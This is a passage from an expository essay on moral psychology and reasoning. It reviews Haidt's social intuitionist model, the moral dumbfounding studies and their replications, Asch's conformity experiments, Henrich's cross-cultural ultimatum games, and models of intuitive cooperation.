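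Suppose the woman looking for a flat feels uneasy at a viewing. She has had several bad landlords, and the agent has just avoided two questions about the boiler, though she hasn't consciously noticed him doing so. Her unease is a response to a real reason for caution. Experience can also correct it, since the unease should fade if she goes on to rent happily from several people who are vague about boilers. On Railton's view, if she hesitates because of this unease, it is a large part of her judgement rather than an interference with it.

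*The heuristics theory of emotions and moderate rationalism* (2022) defends a more cautious position, treating emotions as quick but fallible evidence of value. Fear is evidence of danger and guilt is evidence of wrongdoing, but a person can also find out whether a spider is dangerous by asking an expert, and neither source should always override the other. On this account, evolution largely fixed people's emotional tendencies, so they should work best in situations like those our ancestors faced. Guilt, for instance, is strong when one person visibly hurts another and weak when thousands of people each contribute a little to the same harm.

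Both accounts are probably right about some feelings. Unease about landlords has to be learned, but a fear of heights can persist in someone who knows she is safe behind a railing. Like other intuitions, learned feelings probably deserve trust only under Kahneman and Klein's two conditions.

Railton's view faces a further difficulty, because the feedback that corrects a feeling is often another feeling. If a man enjoys every cigarette as much as he expected to, his enjoyment confirms his liking for cigarettes each time, and the damage comes decades too late to correct it. Railton can say that a person's emotions also respond to what she knows about her future, and no doubt they sometimes do. But then the correction depends partly on her beliefs and reasoning.

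### Anger that pays

The economist Robert Frank defended emotion on different grounds in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In his example, Jones has a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. If Smith takes it, Jones can get it back by going to court, but he will lose $300 in earnings. A purely self-interested Jones would let the matter drop. Smith can predict this, so he steals the briefcase.

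Now suppose Jones gets furious when somebody wrongs him, and would happily give up $300 to see Smith punished. If Smith knows this, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never has to go to court. His temper has saved him $200, although acting on it would have lost him another $100. Frank makes a similar argument about guilt. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is a safer business partner than someone who is honest only when it pays, so she gets opportunities the other person doesn't.

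Both emotions work by making a commitment credible, so other people must be able to detect them. If anyone could fake a conscience, there would be no advantage in having one. Frank thought that signs such as blushing and facial expressions are hard enough to fake that people can often tell whether the emotion is real. He and two colleagues tested this by letting strangers talk for half an hour before a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. The players predicted their partners' choices better than chance, but they made many mistakes, so a skilled impostor could still go undetected.

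Frank repairs the rationalist model by counting anger among Jones's preferences, so Jones still does what is worth doing given those preferences. The argument also implies that a temper others can't see deters nobody, so it is not just an excuse added after the event. But it explains why being an angry person can be beneficial, not why any particular lawsuit is a good idea. If Smith steals the briefcase anyway, perhaps because he has misjudged Jones, Jones will still go to court and will be $100 worse off for it.

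### The Straw Vulcan

Many rationalists would say none of this is an objection to their view, because they never wanted people to be unemotional. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argued in his essay "Feeling Rational" (2007) that an emotion is irrational only if it rests on a mistaken belief or careless thinking. Fear is rational when a hot iron is approaching your face, but not when the iron is cool. A person who sees the world accurately may therefore feel more strongly than one who doesn't.

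Julia Galef, a writer on rationality, made a related point in a 2011 talk called "The Straw Vulcan". The name refers to characters like Spock in *Star Trek*, who are presented as perfectly logical but reason badly, for instance by expecting everybody else to be logical too. The scriptwriters use the failure of Spock's plans to suggest that logic needs some human feeling. Galef replied that a rational person would take other people's emotions into account, use intuition when there was no time for anything else, and need emotions of her own to have any goals.

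Expected utility theory doesn't require a person's preferences to be unemotional. Someone who chooses a smaller flat because she loves the view can satisfy the theory completely. So the common complaint that the rationalist model has no room for feelings is mistaken, at least when applied to the claim that people should choose consistently.

But the formula still requires utilities as inputs. Galef's point that people get their goals from their emotions doesn't explain how a feeling turns into a value, or when it sets the value too high. Damasio's patient could list the advantages of both appointment dates but didn't find either good enough to stop looking. The people in Parr's third study had the opposite problem, because a feeling about one thing changed how much they wanted another.

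Yudkowsky's test of checking the beliefs behind an emotion could help in the second case if people realised what they were doing. It is less useful to the woman choosing between two flats with the same rent, number of rooms and journey to work, when one of them makes her feel gloomy. She may have no false belief to correct, and she still has to decide how much the gloom should count.

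## Fifth view: reasons mostly come after the judgement

If a friend asked the woman why she had turned down the gloomy flat, she would probably mention the small windows or the noise from the road. These may have been her reasons all along, or she may have found them only when asked. Haidt thinks people usually find their moral reasons after reaching a verdict. On this fifth view, intuition produces the judgement, and people reason mainly to justify it to others. The view rejects the rationalist model's claim that conscious reasoning causes judgement. It also challenges the claim about individuals, because it implies that reasoning takes place mostly between people.

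### How one person's judgement reaches another

Haidt calls his theory the social intuitionist model. In this model, a moral intuition is a sudden verdict that comes with a feeling of liking or dislike. Six links connect intuition, judgement and reasoning, within one person and between two people:

1. **Intuition to judgement.** A woman hears what somebody did, and it strikes her as wrong.
2. **Judgement to reasoning.** She searches for arguments to support her verdict.
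3. **Her reasoning to another person's intuitions.** She puts her arguments to a friend, who may come to see the case differently.
4. **Her judgement to another person's intuitions.** The friend picks up her verdict without hearing any argument.
5. **Her reasoning to her own judgement.** She follows an argument to a conclusion that contradicts her intuition.
6. **Her reasoning to her own intuition.** She imagines being in someone else's position and has a new intuition, which competes with the old one.

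Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgement. People can reason their way past an intuition on their own, but he expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. He makes a partial exception for philosophers. His model therefore implies that a person's reasoning changes other people's minds more often than their own.

In Haidt's example, a friend tells you that Robert has treated her badly. You will probably take her side without wondering what reasons Robert might have had. But if Robert is your friend too, you may defend him, she may answer, and the two of you may gradually come to agree. Haidt thinks the better argument works even then by making the listener feel differently about what Robert did, not by its logic. When both people start with strong and opposite feelings, as they often do about abortion, arguing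 may make them disagree more.

### Four reasons for doubt

Haidt offers four reasons to doubt that reasoning causes moral judgement. One is that people evaluate things extremely fast. After watching a stranger for as little as five seconds, they form almost the same impression as they do after watching for much longer.

People also tend to argue for what they already believe, as a lawyer argues for a client. In a well-known experiment, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the studies that supported their view and looked hard for flaws in the others.

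His third reason is that people invent explanations without realising it. Researchers gave volunteers electric shocks, and told some of them that a pill they had taken would cause symptoms such as a pounding heart. The pill did nothing, but this group put up with four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they felt. Only a quarter of them said they had made this connection. Others gave different explanations, and one suggested that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy.

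Children also sometimes give reasons that don't explain their moral judgements. A child may say that hitting is wrong "because she'll get punished". But young children also say that hitting would be wrong even if nobody punished it, so they can't be judging it by whether it gets punished.

Finally, Haidt argues that people's moral behaviour depends more on their emotions than on how well they reason. Psychopaths know the rules and understand that their actions hurt people, but don't care. Damasio's patients could solve moral problems on paper but still behaved badly.

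These arguments vary in strength. The evidence about psychopaths mainly concerns what makes people act on a moral judgement, not how they reach it. The shock experiment shows that people can be wrong about the causes of their own behaviour, but it involved no moral question. The evidence about the children is more relevant, although they may have had another reason they didn't state, such as that hitting hurts. Haidt notes that much of his evidence comes from outside morality, and he presents the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact.

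### Julie and Mark

The most famous evidence for the model comes from a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who are travelling in France during their college holidays. One night, in a cabin by the sea, they decide it would be fun to have sex. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it a secret, which brings them closer together. Was it OK for them to do this?

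In *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy presented the story to about 30 students at the University of Virginia. A researcher played devil's advocate. If students mentioned inbreeding, he could remind them of the contraception, and if they said the siblings would suffer emotionally, he could point out that no harm had come to them. According to Haidt, many people eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

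At the start, 20% of the students said the siblings' behaviour was OK. By the end of the interview, 32% did, a difference of about four people in this small group. The others seemed to show moral dumbfounding, which means holding on to a moral judgement, stubbornly and with some puzzlement, without reasons to support it.

Dumbfounding seems to be a serious problem for the rationalist model, because a judgement produced by reasons should disappear when those reasons are taken away. This argument works only if the researcher really did take the students' reasons away, and for many years almost nobody checked. The study appeared as a departmental report at Lund University and never went through peer review. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* notes that nobody had directly replicated it either, although psychologists and philosophers discussed it constantly.

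### Did anyone believe the story?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, began by asking 24 students how believable they found the story's claims, on a scale from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that sex would leave the relationship unharmed (25) or that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

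In the next study, 28 students took part in an interview modelled on the original, and 21 disapproved of the act. The interviewer told nearly all of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict, but most withdrew earlier reasons, and 15 chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. These responses resemble dumbfounding, but when the interviewer then asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no.

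So they had reasons but had stopped mentioning them. When the interviewer pointed this out, some students couldn't explain it. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm. Some had even dropped reasons that the interviewer hadn't addressed. Ten students had said that incest breaks a moral rule, which would be true however well things turned out, yet seven of them later said they had no strong reason.

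In their third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over several weeks and looked for those who had no reason to object to the siblings' behaviour. To qualify, a student had to believe that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Fourteen students qualified. Ten had already said that the behaviour was OK, as the rationalist model predicts.

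The researchers interviewed the other four. One said he had only meant that society disapproves. One changed her verdict on the siblings, and one gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable. The last admitted that his views were inconsistent but changed none of them. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

That figure is too low to be fair to Haidt, because most of the 53 had reasons and so could not have shown dumbfounding. Of the four who disapproved without an obvious reason, one persisted, but four people are far too few to give a reliable rate. More usefully, most objectors didn't accept the story's assurances, so the original interview could not distinguish people without reasons from people who had stopped giving them.

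### Which came first?

In the students' surveys, disbelief in a happy ending predicted disapproval better than disgust did. This doesn't settle whether the disbelief or the disapproval came first. People who already think an act is wrong may conclude that it must hurt somebody, and Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their students may have done so. Haidt had made the same objection to a study in which people who thought life begins at conception usually opposed abortion. The belief might cause the opposition, but people might also adopt it to support their feeling that abortion is wrong.

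To find out whether beliefs about harm affect a moral verdict, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether the verdict changes. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, did something close to this. They started by observing that people condemn a drunk driver even if he gets home safely, because he put others at risk. Julie and Mark also took a risk that happened to turn out well, so telling people that no harm resulted does not answer the objection that it could have.

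In their first experiment, 238 Americans read a milder version of the story, in which the two are first cousins, and a second story about a woman who cooks and eats human flesh. People who thought harm was a more likely result judged the act more wrong (the correlation was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibal). Another experiment drew some people's attention to harms that might have happened but didn't, and their verdicts became harsher.

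This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that at least one good reason affects people's verdicts on supposedly harmless acts. Haidt could reply that thinking about possible harms triggers a new intuition, which his model allows. He may be right, but the intuition would then be a response to a risk that matters, and it is less clear how this counts against the rationalist.

In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) argue that people object to acts that outsiders find harmless because their own culture leads them to see harm in those acts. They describe interviews in which Brahmin Indians condemned a son for eating chicken soon after his father's death. An American might see no victim, but these Brahmins thought that the meal would keep the father's soul from the afterlife. This explanation works well because an interviewer can find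 out about the belief separately from the moral judgement. But if researchers counted any sense that something is bad as a perception of harm, no judgement could ever contradict the theory.

### Dumbfounding outside the West

Later studies also found dumbfounding, but less than the original interviews suggested. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in interviews and on computers. In the two computer tasks of their final study, 20% and 16% of people admitted to having no reason. Including people who wrote only something like "it's just wrong" raised the figures to 32% and 24%. The higher figures are appropriate only if a statement like "incest is wrong" repeats the verdict rather than stating a principle.

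In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the stricter measure to look for dumbfounding outside the West. After several counterarguments, people chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The table shows the percentage who chose the third answer.

| Story | Chinese sample (42 people) | Indian sample (181 people) | Mainly Middle Eastern and North African sample (253 people) |
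|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings have sex | 17% | 18% | not used |
| Laboratory assistant eats part of a corpse | 31% | 24% | not used |
| Family eats its dead dog | not used | not used | 16% |
| Man breaks a promise to his dying mother | not used | not used | 9% |
| Man steals a drug to save his wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Someone pushes a man off a bridge to save five others | 21% | 26% | 19% |

Another 123 Chinese students read only the story about the corpse, and 38% of them couldn't give a reason. In each of the three samples in the table, between 39% and 50% of people were dumbfounded by at least one story.

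These percentages include people who saw nothing wrong. Among those who still thought at the end that the siblings' behaviour was wrong, about 30% in both the Chinese and the Indian samples couldn't give a reason. That is a substantial minority, but most objectors thought they had a reason. Nearly all the participants were students or graduates, so the results are weak evidence about these countries as a whole.

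People who said they had a reason had to type it in, which may have tempted some to say they had none. If so, people should have said this more often on later stories, once they knew they would have to type. But in the two larger samples, the order of the stories made no clear difference.

McHugh and colleagues also object to how Royzman and his colleagues decided who had a reason, because a person may agree with a principle that a researcher suggests without having used it to reach a verdict. By their estimate, the earlier criteria had a false exclusion rate of 50%, compared with less than 10% for their own. Using their own criteria, they still found dumbfounding in 17% to 19% of people who read about the siblings.

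So dumbfounding is real, but it is much less common than the first study implied. It is also weak evidence about what causes moral judgement, because someone who can't state a reason may still have one. It doesn't show that disgust is responsible either, since people were often dumbfounded by the man on the bridge and the stolen drug, neither of which is particularly disgusting. It does show that some people feel entitled to a moral judgement they can't defend, even to themselves, which Kohlberg's picture of moral thinkers doesn't lead one to expect.

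### Reasoning as something people do together

If reasoning is so often biased and late, it seems strange that people have the ability at all. In 2011, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved to help people convince others with arguments and assess the arguments others give them. They call this the argumentative theory.

People depend on each other for information but can't safely believe everything they hear. When a listener doesn't trust a speaker enough to accept her claim, she can give an argument that shows why it is true, and he can check the argument without trusting her.

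On this theory, bias is useful to a speaker because she needs arguments for her own side to persuade others. She has little need to perfect them in advance, since she can answer her listener's objections as they come up. But when a person thinks alone, she collects arguments for what she already believes and, with nobody to object, finds them good enough and becomes more confident.

The theory therefore predicts that people will be lazy about their own arguments and strict about other people's. Emmanuel Trouche and three colleagues, including Mercier, tested this in 2016. People solved some reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they evaluated answers and explanations presented as other people's, but one of these was their own. Many didn't notice, and more than half of those who didn't rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when it was a bad one.

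### Four cards

The best-known evidence about groups comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether it is true?

Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, because the rule doesn't say that even numbers need vowels.

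In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of the 32 students who worked alone got the right answer, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six.

Discussion seems to have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone. If each student had a 9% chance of solving the puzzle, a group of six would contain at least one solver 43% of the time (1 − 0.91⁶), well short of the 75% of groups that solved it. The samples are small, so the 9% and 75% figures are rough. Even a group that contained a solver had to recognise that the solver was right, although most of its members had probably started with the same wrong answer.

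This is hard to explain if people only copy each other, because copying would usually spread the most common mistake. It also seems to conflict with Haidt's suggestion that arguments persuade by giving listeners new feelings, since people don't have strong feelings about a card with a 7 on it. But his suggestion was about moral arguments, and moral disputes rarely have an answer that anyone can check once they see it, as the card puzzle does. Even so, some conversations do change people's political opinions. Mercier and Sperber also accept that discussion can make matters worse in a group whose members already agree, because everyone argues for the same side.

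The card puzzle doesn't show why reasoning evolved. People might argue well in groups even if reasoning had evolved for some other purpose, such as planning. The evidence that people reason better in groups is considerably stronger than the evidence for why reasoning evolved. But the group finding alone casts doubt on the view of the agent as a self-contained individual. If people reason best when others object, testing them one at a time will make them look worse at reasoning than they are.

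### Intuitions that began as reasons

Rationalists have replied that reasoning may shape intuitions more than it seems to. In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, the psychologist Cordelia Fine (2006) argues that people can stop an intuition before it becomes a judgement. She describes an experiment in which people listened to an elderly woman called Hilda talk about herself, while switching off a light bulb every time it came on. Those who expected to work with her for a cash prize relied less on stereotypes of old women when they judged her. They were also slower to switch off the bulb, which suggests that they were giving her more of their attention.

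Here effortful thinking seems to have affected the judgement before people made it. But the judgement was about someone's personality rather than right and wrong, and people made the effort because money depended on it. Haidt already accepts that reasoning can work when people have time, want to be accurate and have no verdict to defend. The disagreement is about how often that happens, which a laboratory experiment can't settle.

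Fine also argues, more ambitiously, that moral reasoning can become automatic through practice, so a quick judgement may come from slow thinking in the past. The psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom had made a similar argument in 2003, in a reply to Haidt. For example, someone might decide that stereotyping people is wrong and then catch herself doing it. She feels guilty, which makes her hesitate in similar situations. After enough practice, she may judge people more fairly without thinking about it.

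People can work out a moral judgement once and reuse it later without repeating the reasoning. A woman who gave up meat years ago after reading about factory farms may now recoil at the smell of bacon. Her disgust is immediate, but an argument lies behind it.

The reply doesn't work for every intuition, because many people have never thought about why incest is wrong. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as right or wrong through repetition, sometimes by deliberately applying a rule until it becomes a habit, and sometimes without any discussion. People are especially unlikely to discuss taboos. In 2016, a committee of the Scottish parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, and didn't debate its arguments. So we need to know something about how a person acquired an intuition before we can defend it as the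 result of reasoning.

### Reasoning nobody notices

The philosopher Joshua May goes further in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He counts a process as reasoning if it forms one belief on the basis of others, whether or not the person is aware of it. On this definition, people may be reasoning when they have an intuition.

Suppose a man stirs white powder from a jar marked "sugar" into a friend's coffee, and the powder turns out to be poison. Most people would blame him far less than a man who knew it was poison. They don't need to think about it, but their verdict depends on what each man believed and intended. May argues that moral judgements follow distinctions like this too closely to be mere gut reactions, even when people can't state the distinctions.

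He also doubts that emotion alone has much power to produce moral judgements. If it did, disgust at something unrelated, such as a bad smell, should make people condemn others more harshly. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies that tested this. They found a very small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. This counts against a simple version of the fifth view, but it doesn't show that disgust at the act itself has no influence.

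May and Haidt disagree partly about the word "reasoning". Haidt also regards intuition as a kind of cognition, but he requires reasoning to have some conscious steps, so he would call May's unconscious reasoning intuition. The factual question is whether these quick judgements respond to what matters, and they often seem to. May's view also passes the test for a repair, because it could turn out to be wrong. It implies that verdicts should change when relevant facts change and stay the same when only the smell of the room changes.

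However, both replies keep a role for reasoning by dropping the requirement that it be conscious at the time of the judgement. Fine's trained intuitions require conscious reasoning only earlier, and May's inferences might never require it. Rationalists who do this make moral reasons harder to check. Kohlberg's moral thinker could say why she had reached her verdict, so she could check her reasons or let someone else challenge them. If her reasoning is unconscious, she has to guess at it, and she may guess wrong. A critic could then refute everything she says about inbreeding without addressing her real worry, which may be about what happens to Julie and Mark when they go home.

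## Sixth view: situation and culture form the agent

In Haidt's model, friends can change each other's moral intuitions, but each brings her own to the conversation. On the sixth view, those mostly came from other people too. Verweij, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, complain that in rational choice theory other people affect a person's choices only because she has to anticipate what they will do, and have no effect on what she wants. Supporters of the sixth view think that circumstances and culture shape her wants, habits and idea of a fair deal, so explanations should start there rather than with an individual and her preferences.

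Situationists, who include psychologists and philosophers, hold that small features of a situation often affect conduct more than character or convictions do. Anthropologists tend to stress what people learn over many years from those around them.

### Saying what the others say

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a reference line. The task is so easy that people answering alone hardly ever get it wrong. But each student sat with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch, and who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn. When they did, the 123 students answered wrongly 36.8% of the time.

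This result has held up well. Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* (2023) reports a replication with 210 people at the University of Bern, which found an error rate of 33%. It also cites a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the Bern study and one from Bosnia and Herzegovina as successes.

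Franzen and Mader paid half of their participants a Swiss franc for each correct answer, and the error rate among those paid was 25%. They also asked all participants about politics. When the rest of the group said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the rest of the group said no. Across five such questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. The participants were students answering rather general questions among strangers, so people may well hold more firmly to opinions they care about.

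The walker who copied her colleagues' umbrellas might have taken them as evidence of rain or wanted to avoid looking foolish, and Asch's students could have had either motive. When he let students write their answers privately, they made far fewer errors, so embarrassment seems to have mattered a great deal. The experiment with Swiss francs supports a similar reading, since people conformed less when it lost them money. A defender of the rationalist model can therefore treat embarrassment as a disadvantage that people weigh against other things, and this explanation makes predictions that could have failed. Asch's result is harder to reconcile with the claim that individuals do their own judging, at least in public. Even so, people gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time when everyone else in the room disagreed with them.

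### Findings that did not hold up

Several other famous findings cannot be used against the model. In a 1972 study, 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a payphone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with only 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Philosophers cited this as evidence that luck matters more than character, but later attempts to repeat the study found no such effect.

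In 1996, John Bargh and two colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after reading words associated with old age. When a Belgian team repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing, the words made no difference. The theory of ego depletion holds that self-control runs down with use, but when 23 laboratories tested it in 2016, they found an effect close to zero.

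In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Archive material shows that the organisers had coached the guards to be tough, so the experiment can't show what the role alone does to people.

These failures weaken the popular idea that trivial cues constantly steer people without their knowledge. They don't affect Asch's finding, which involves a pressure that anyone in the room would feel.

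### Dividing a day's wages

The best evidence about culture comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. They divide the money that way if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if he rejects the offer. They play once and never learn each other's identity.

Suppose both players care only about their own income, and both know this. The responder should accept any offer above zero, because something is better than nothing, so the proposer should offer the smallest amount possible. University students instead usually offer between 40% and 50%, and reject offers of 20% about half the time.

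Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, wanted to know whether this was human nature or just how students behave. Researchers familiar with the local people ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries, usually with at least a day's wages at stake. The table shows some of the results.

| Society | Main livelihood | Average offer | Rejections |
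|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting and trade | 57% | 4 of 20 (to offers the researcher made up) |
| Aché, Paraguay | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Gardening | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Gardening | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | Gardening | 25% | 0 of 14 |

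Proposers did not commonly offer the minimum in any of the 15 societies. Responders came closer to the prediction. In about half of the societies, they accepted nearly every offer, although in some of these they rarely received a low one. The Machiguenga did receive low offers, mostly under 30%, and rejected only one.

### Was it fear of rejection?

A selfish proposer might make a generous offer because she expects the responder to reject a low one. Henrich and his colleagues tested this by using the actual rejections to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most. Wherever they could estimate this, the average offer was higher than the most profitable one, although in about half of these societies the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

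An ordinary dislike of risk does not explain the gap. Dislike of risk could account for the offers of the Shona in Zimbabwe only if people would give up an even chance of $9 for four cents, and nobody that averse to risk could run a farm. Two of the groups also chose between gambles, and both preferred risk.

Pessimism explains the offers better. Proposers could not see the rejection figures, and in six societies the average offer was just above what a proposer would choose if she took the most pessimistic view of the responders consistent with the data. Selfishness could reasonably explain those offers, but it doesn't explain giving in the dictator game, where the other player has to take whatever he gets. In that game, the Orma of Kenya, the Hadza and the Tsimane gave away an average of 31%, 20% and 32% respectively.

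Pessimism also does not explain why groups differ so much. In one Ecuadorian community, the Achuar and the Quichua live together and often intermarry. The researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of rejection. The Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%.

### Whales, gifts and markets

Players often seem to have treated the game like something they already knew. In Lamalera, a designated person divides each whale among the crew and many others. The researcher there used packs of cigarettes instead of money so that the game wouldn't look like gambling, and most proposers split the packs equally. The Orma also played a game in which they contributed to a common fund. They recognised it as a *harambee*, the local collection for a road or a school, and gave 58% of their money.

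The Au and their neighbours the Gnau sometimes offered more than half, and responders often refused these offers. In their villages, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver, who may demand repayment at a bad moment. Refusing such a gift makes sense there, but the game was anonymous, so nobody could have called in the debt.

The researchers ranked the societies on two scales to explain the differences between them. One was how much people's livelihood depends on cooperating with people outside the close family, as it does in whale hunting. The other combined the use of markets with the size and political complexity of the society. Together the two scales accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. People who cooperated and traded more in daily life offered more.

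The researchers made these rankings by discussion after running the games, which left some room for bias. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reported a second round, in which Henrich and 13 colleagues used a better measure, the share of its calories that a household bought. They replaced ten of the societies and found the same pattern. Offers were about 2 to 3.4 points higher for each extra 20 percentage points of bought food, even after controlling for income, wealth and education.

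This correlation does not show that markets make people fair, because fair-minded people may find it easier to trade, or a third factor could produce both. Offers in the second round also tended to be higher among Christians and Muslims, but this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences between continents. Henrich also cited experiments in which religious words made people more generous, but a later replication of the best-known one found no effect.

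Low offers needn't mean selfishness either. Henrich argues in an article on the website Evonomics that people in small societies keep the money for family and friends, to whom they owe far more than to an unknown partner. *Markets, Religion, Community Size and the Evolution of Fairness?* (2025) goes further and rejects the idea that fairness arose with markets and world religions. It points out that hunter-gatherers in many parts of the world share food according to need and have formal rules for distributing essential goods. The two positions differ less than they seem to if the games mostly measure how people treat anonymous strangers, whom hunter-gatherers rarely deal with.

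In the first study, the society a person belonged to accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, and sex, age, schooling and relative wealth didn't explain the rest. Culture helps to predict the average Machiguenga offer, but it is much less useful for predicting what a particular Machiguenga will do.

### A recipe nobody can explain

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich argues that inherited practices can reflect more knowledge than anybody's reasons for them. His best example is bitter manioc, a root that produces cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them.

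Suppose one of these women decides to find out which steps are necessary. She tries only boiling the roots, which removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. Her family enjoys the meal and she saves hours of work, so she drops the other steps. But the roots still contain enough cyanide to harm the family over several years, and by then she is unlikely to suspect the roots. A woman who does all the steps only because her mother did is better off. Henrich adds that the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the method for preparing it, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in Africa.

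The example works because the woman lacks quick or clear feedback, one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for learning from experience. A community can still arrive at a good method if families that use it stay healthier and others copy them. For a person who can't test a practice herself, its survival over many generations is some evidence in its favour.

The survival of a practice isn't strong evidence that it works, because harmful practices survive too. European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years. In the 1830s, the French doctor Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients who had been bled at different stages of the disease and found that the treatment did little good. Bloodletting had lasted because feedback was slow, and it took deliberate counting to show that the tradition was a bad one.

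People also drop traditions without help from scientists. The Aché were full-time foragers until about three decades before Henrich's study, but by the time of the study they lived largely on manioc from their own gardens. Many Sangu in Tanzania switch between herding and farming during their lives. African farmers have found ways of soaking and fermenting manioc that remove most of the poison. So people do test what they inherit, but they can do it well only when they can see the results. The manioc case therefore shows a limit of individual reasoning but doesn't discredit it. It even gives a reasonable person grounds to follow some customs she can't justify step by step.

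### Storing what usually pays

If people learn customs from a society in which cooperation usually benefits them, their intuitions may come to favour cooperation even where it doesn't. In *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) model this idea mathematically and call it the social heuristics hypothesis.

In the model, people meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or does not. Some meetings are one-off dilemmas, in which a person who cooperates loses c and her partner gains b, so she always does better by refusing. Other meetings have future consequences, such as a damaged reputation, which make cooperation worthwhile as long as the partner cooperates too. The probability of this second kind of meeting is p.

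Intuition takes no effort, but in the simplest version of the model a person can't use it to tell the two kinds of meeting apart. She can do so by deliberating, which takes an amount of time and attention that varies from one meeting to the next. Natural selection then favours one of two types of person. One refuses by intuition and never deliberates. The other cooperates by intuition but sometimes deliberates, and refuses if she finds that she is in a one-off dilemma. The second type can persist only if p is greater than c/b.

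Deliberating benefits her only in the dilemmas, where it saves her c. The most effort it is worth to her is therefore

T = c × (1 − p)

Suppose c = 1, b = 4 and p = 0.6, and the effort of deliberating is spread evenly between 0 and 1. She deliberates when the effort is below 0.4, which happens in 40% of meetings. If she deliberates and the meeting turns out to be a dilemma, she refuses to cooperate. She cooperates in all other meetings. If she had no time to think, she would cooperate in every dilemma.

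Bear and his colleagues also consider the possibility that deliberation is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and p rises to 0.8. Deliberating gains her 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 on average by stopping her from cooperating in dilemmas. But it loses her 0.8 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.24 by stopping her from cooperating when she would have benefited, so she does better never to deliberate. When intuition can partly recognise the situation, selection may still favour ignoring the clues and cooperating every time, provided that cooperation is beneficial often enough. A simple rule can therefore give better results than a more complex strategy, much as Gigerenzer claimed for take-the-best.

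The model explains generosity to strangers without assuming that anybody prefers it. If learning works roughly as natural selection does in the model, people from societies where cooperating seldom benefits them should have less generous intuitions, which fits the ultimatum game results. The model also implies that people cooperate more in a one-off game when they have to decide quickly. David Rand and two colleagues had reported this in 2012, and Bear and his colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in support.

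Later replications gave much weaker support. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the 2012 experiments, in which people decided how much to give to a common fund. Those who had to decide within ten seconds gave 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait. When the researchers counted only people who obeyed the time limits, the hurried group gave about 10 points more. But this comparison is not a fair test, because it leaves out the two-thirds of the hurried group who missed the deadline, and people who decide quickly may be more generous anyway.

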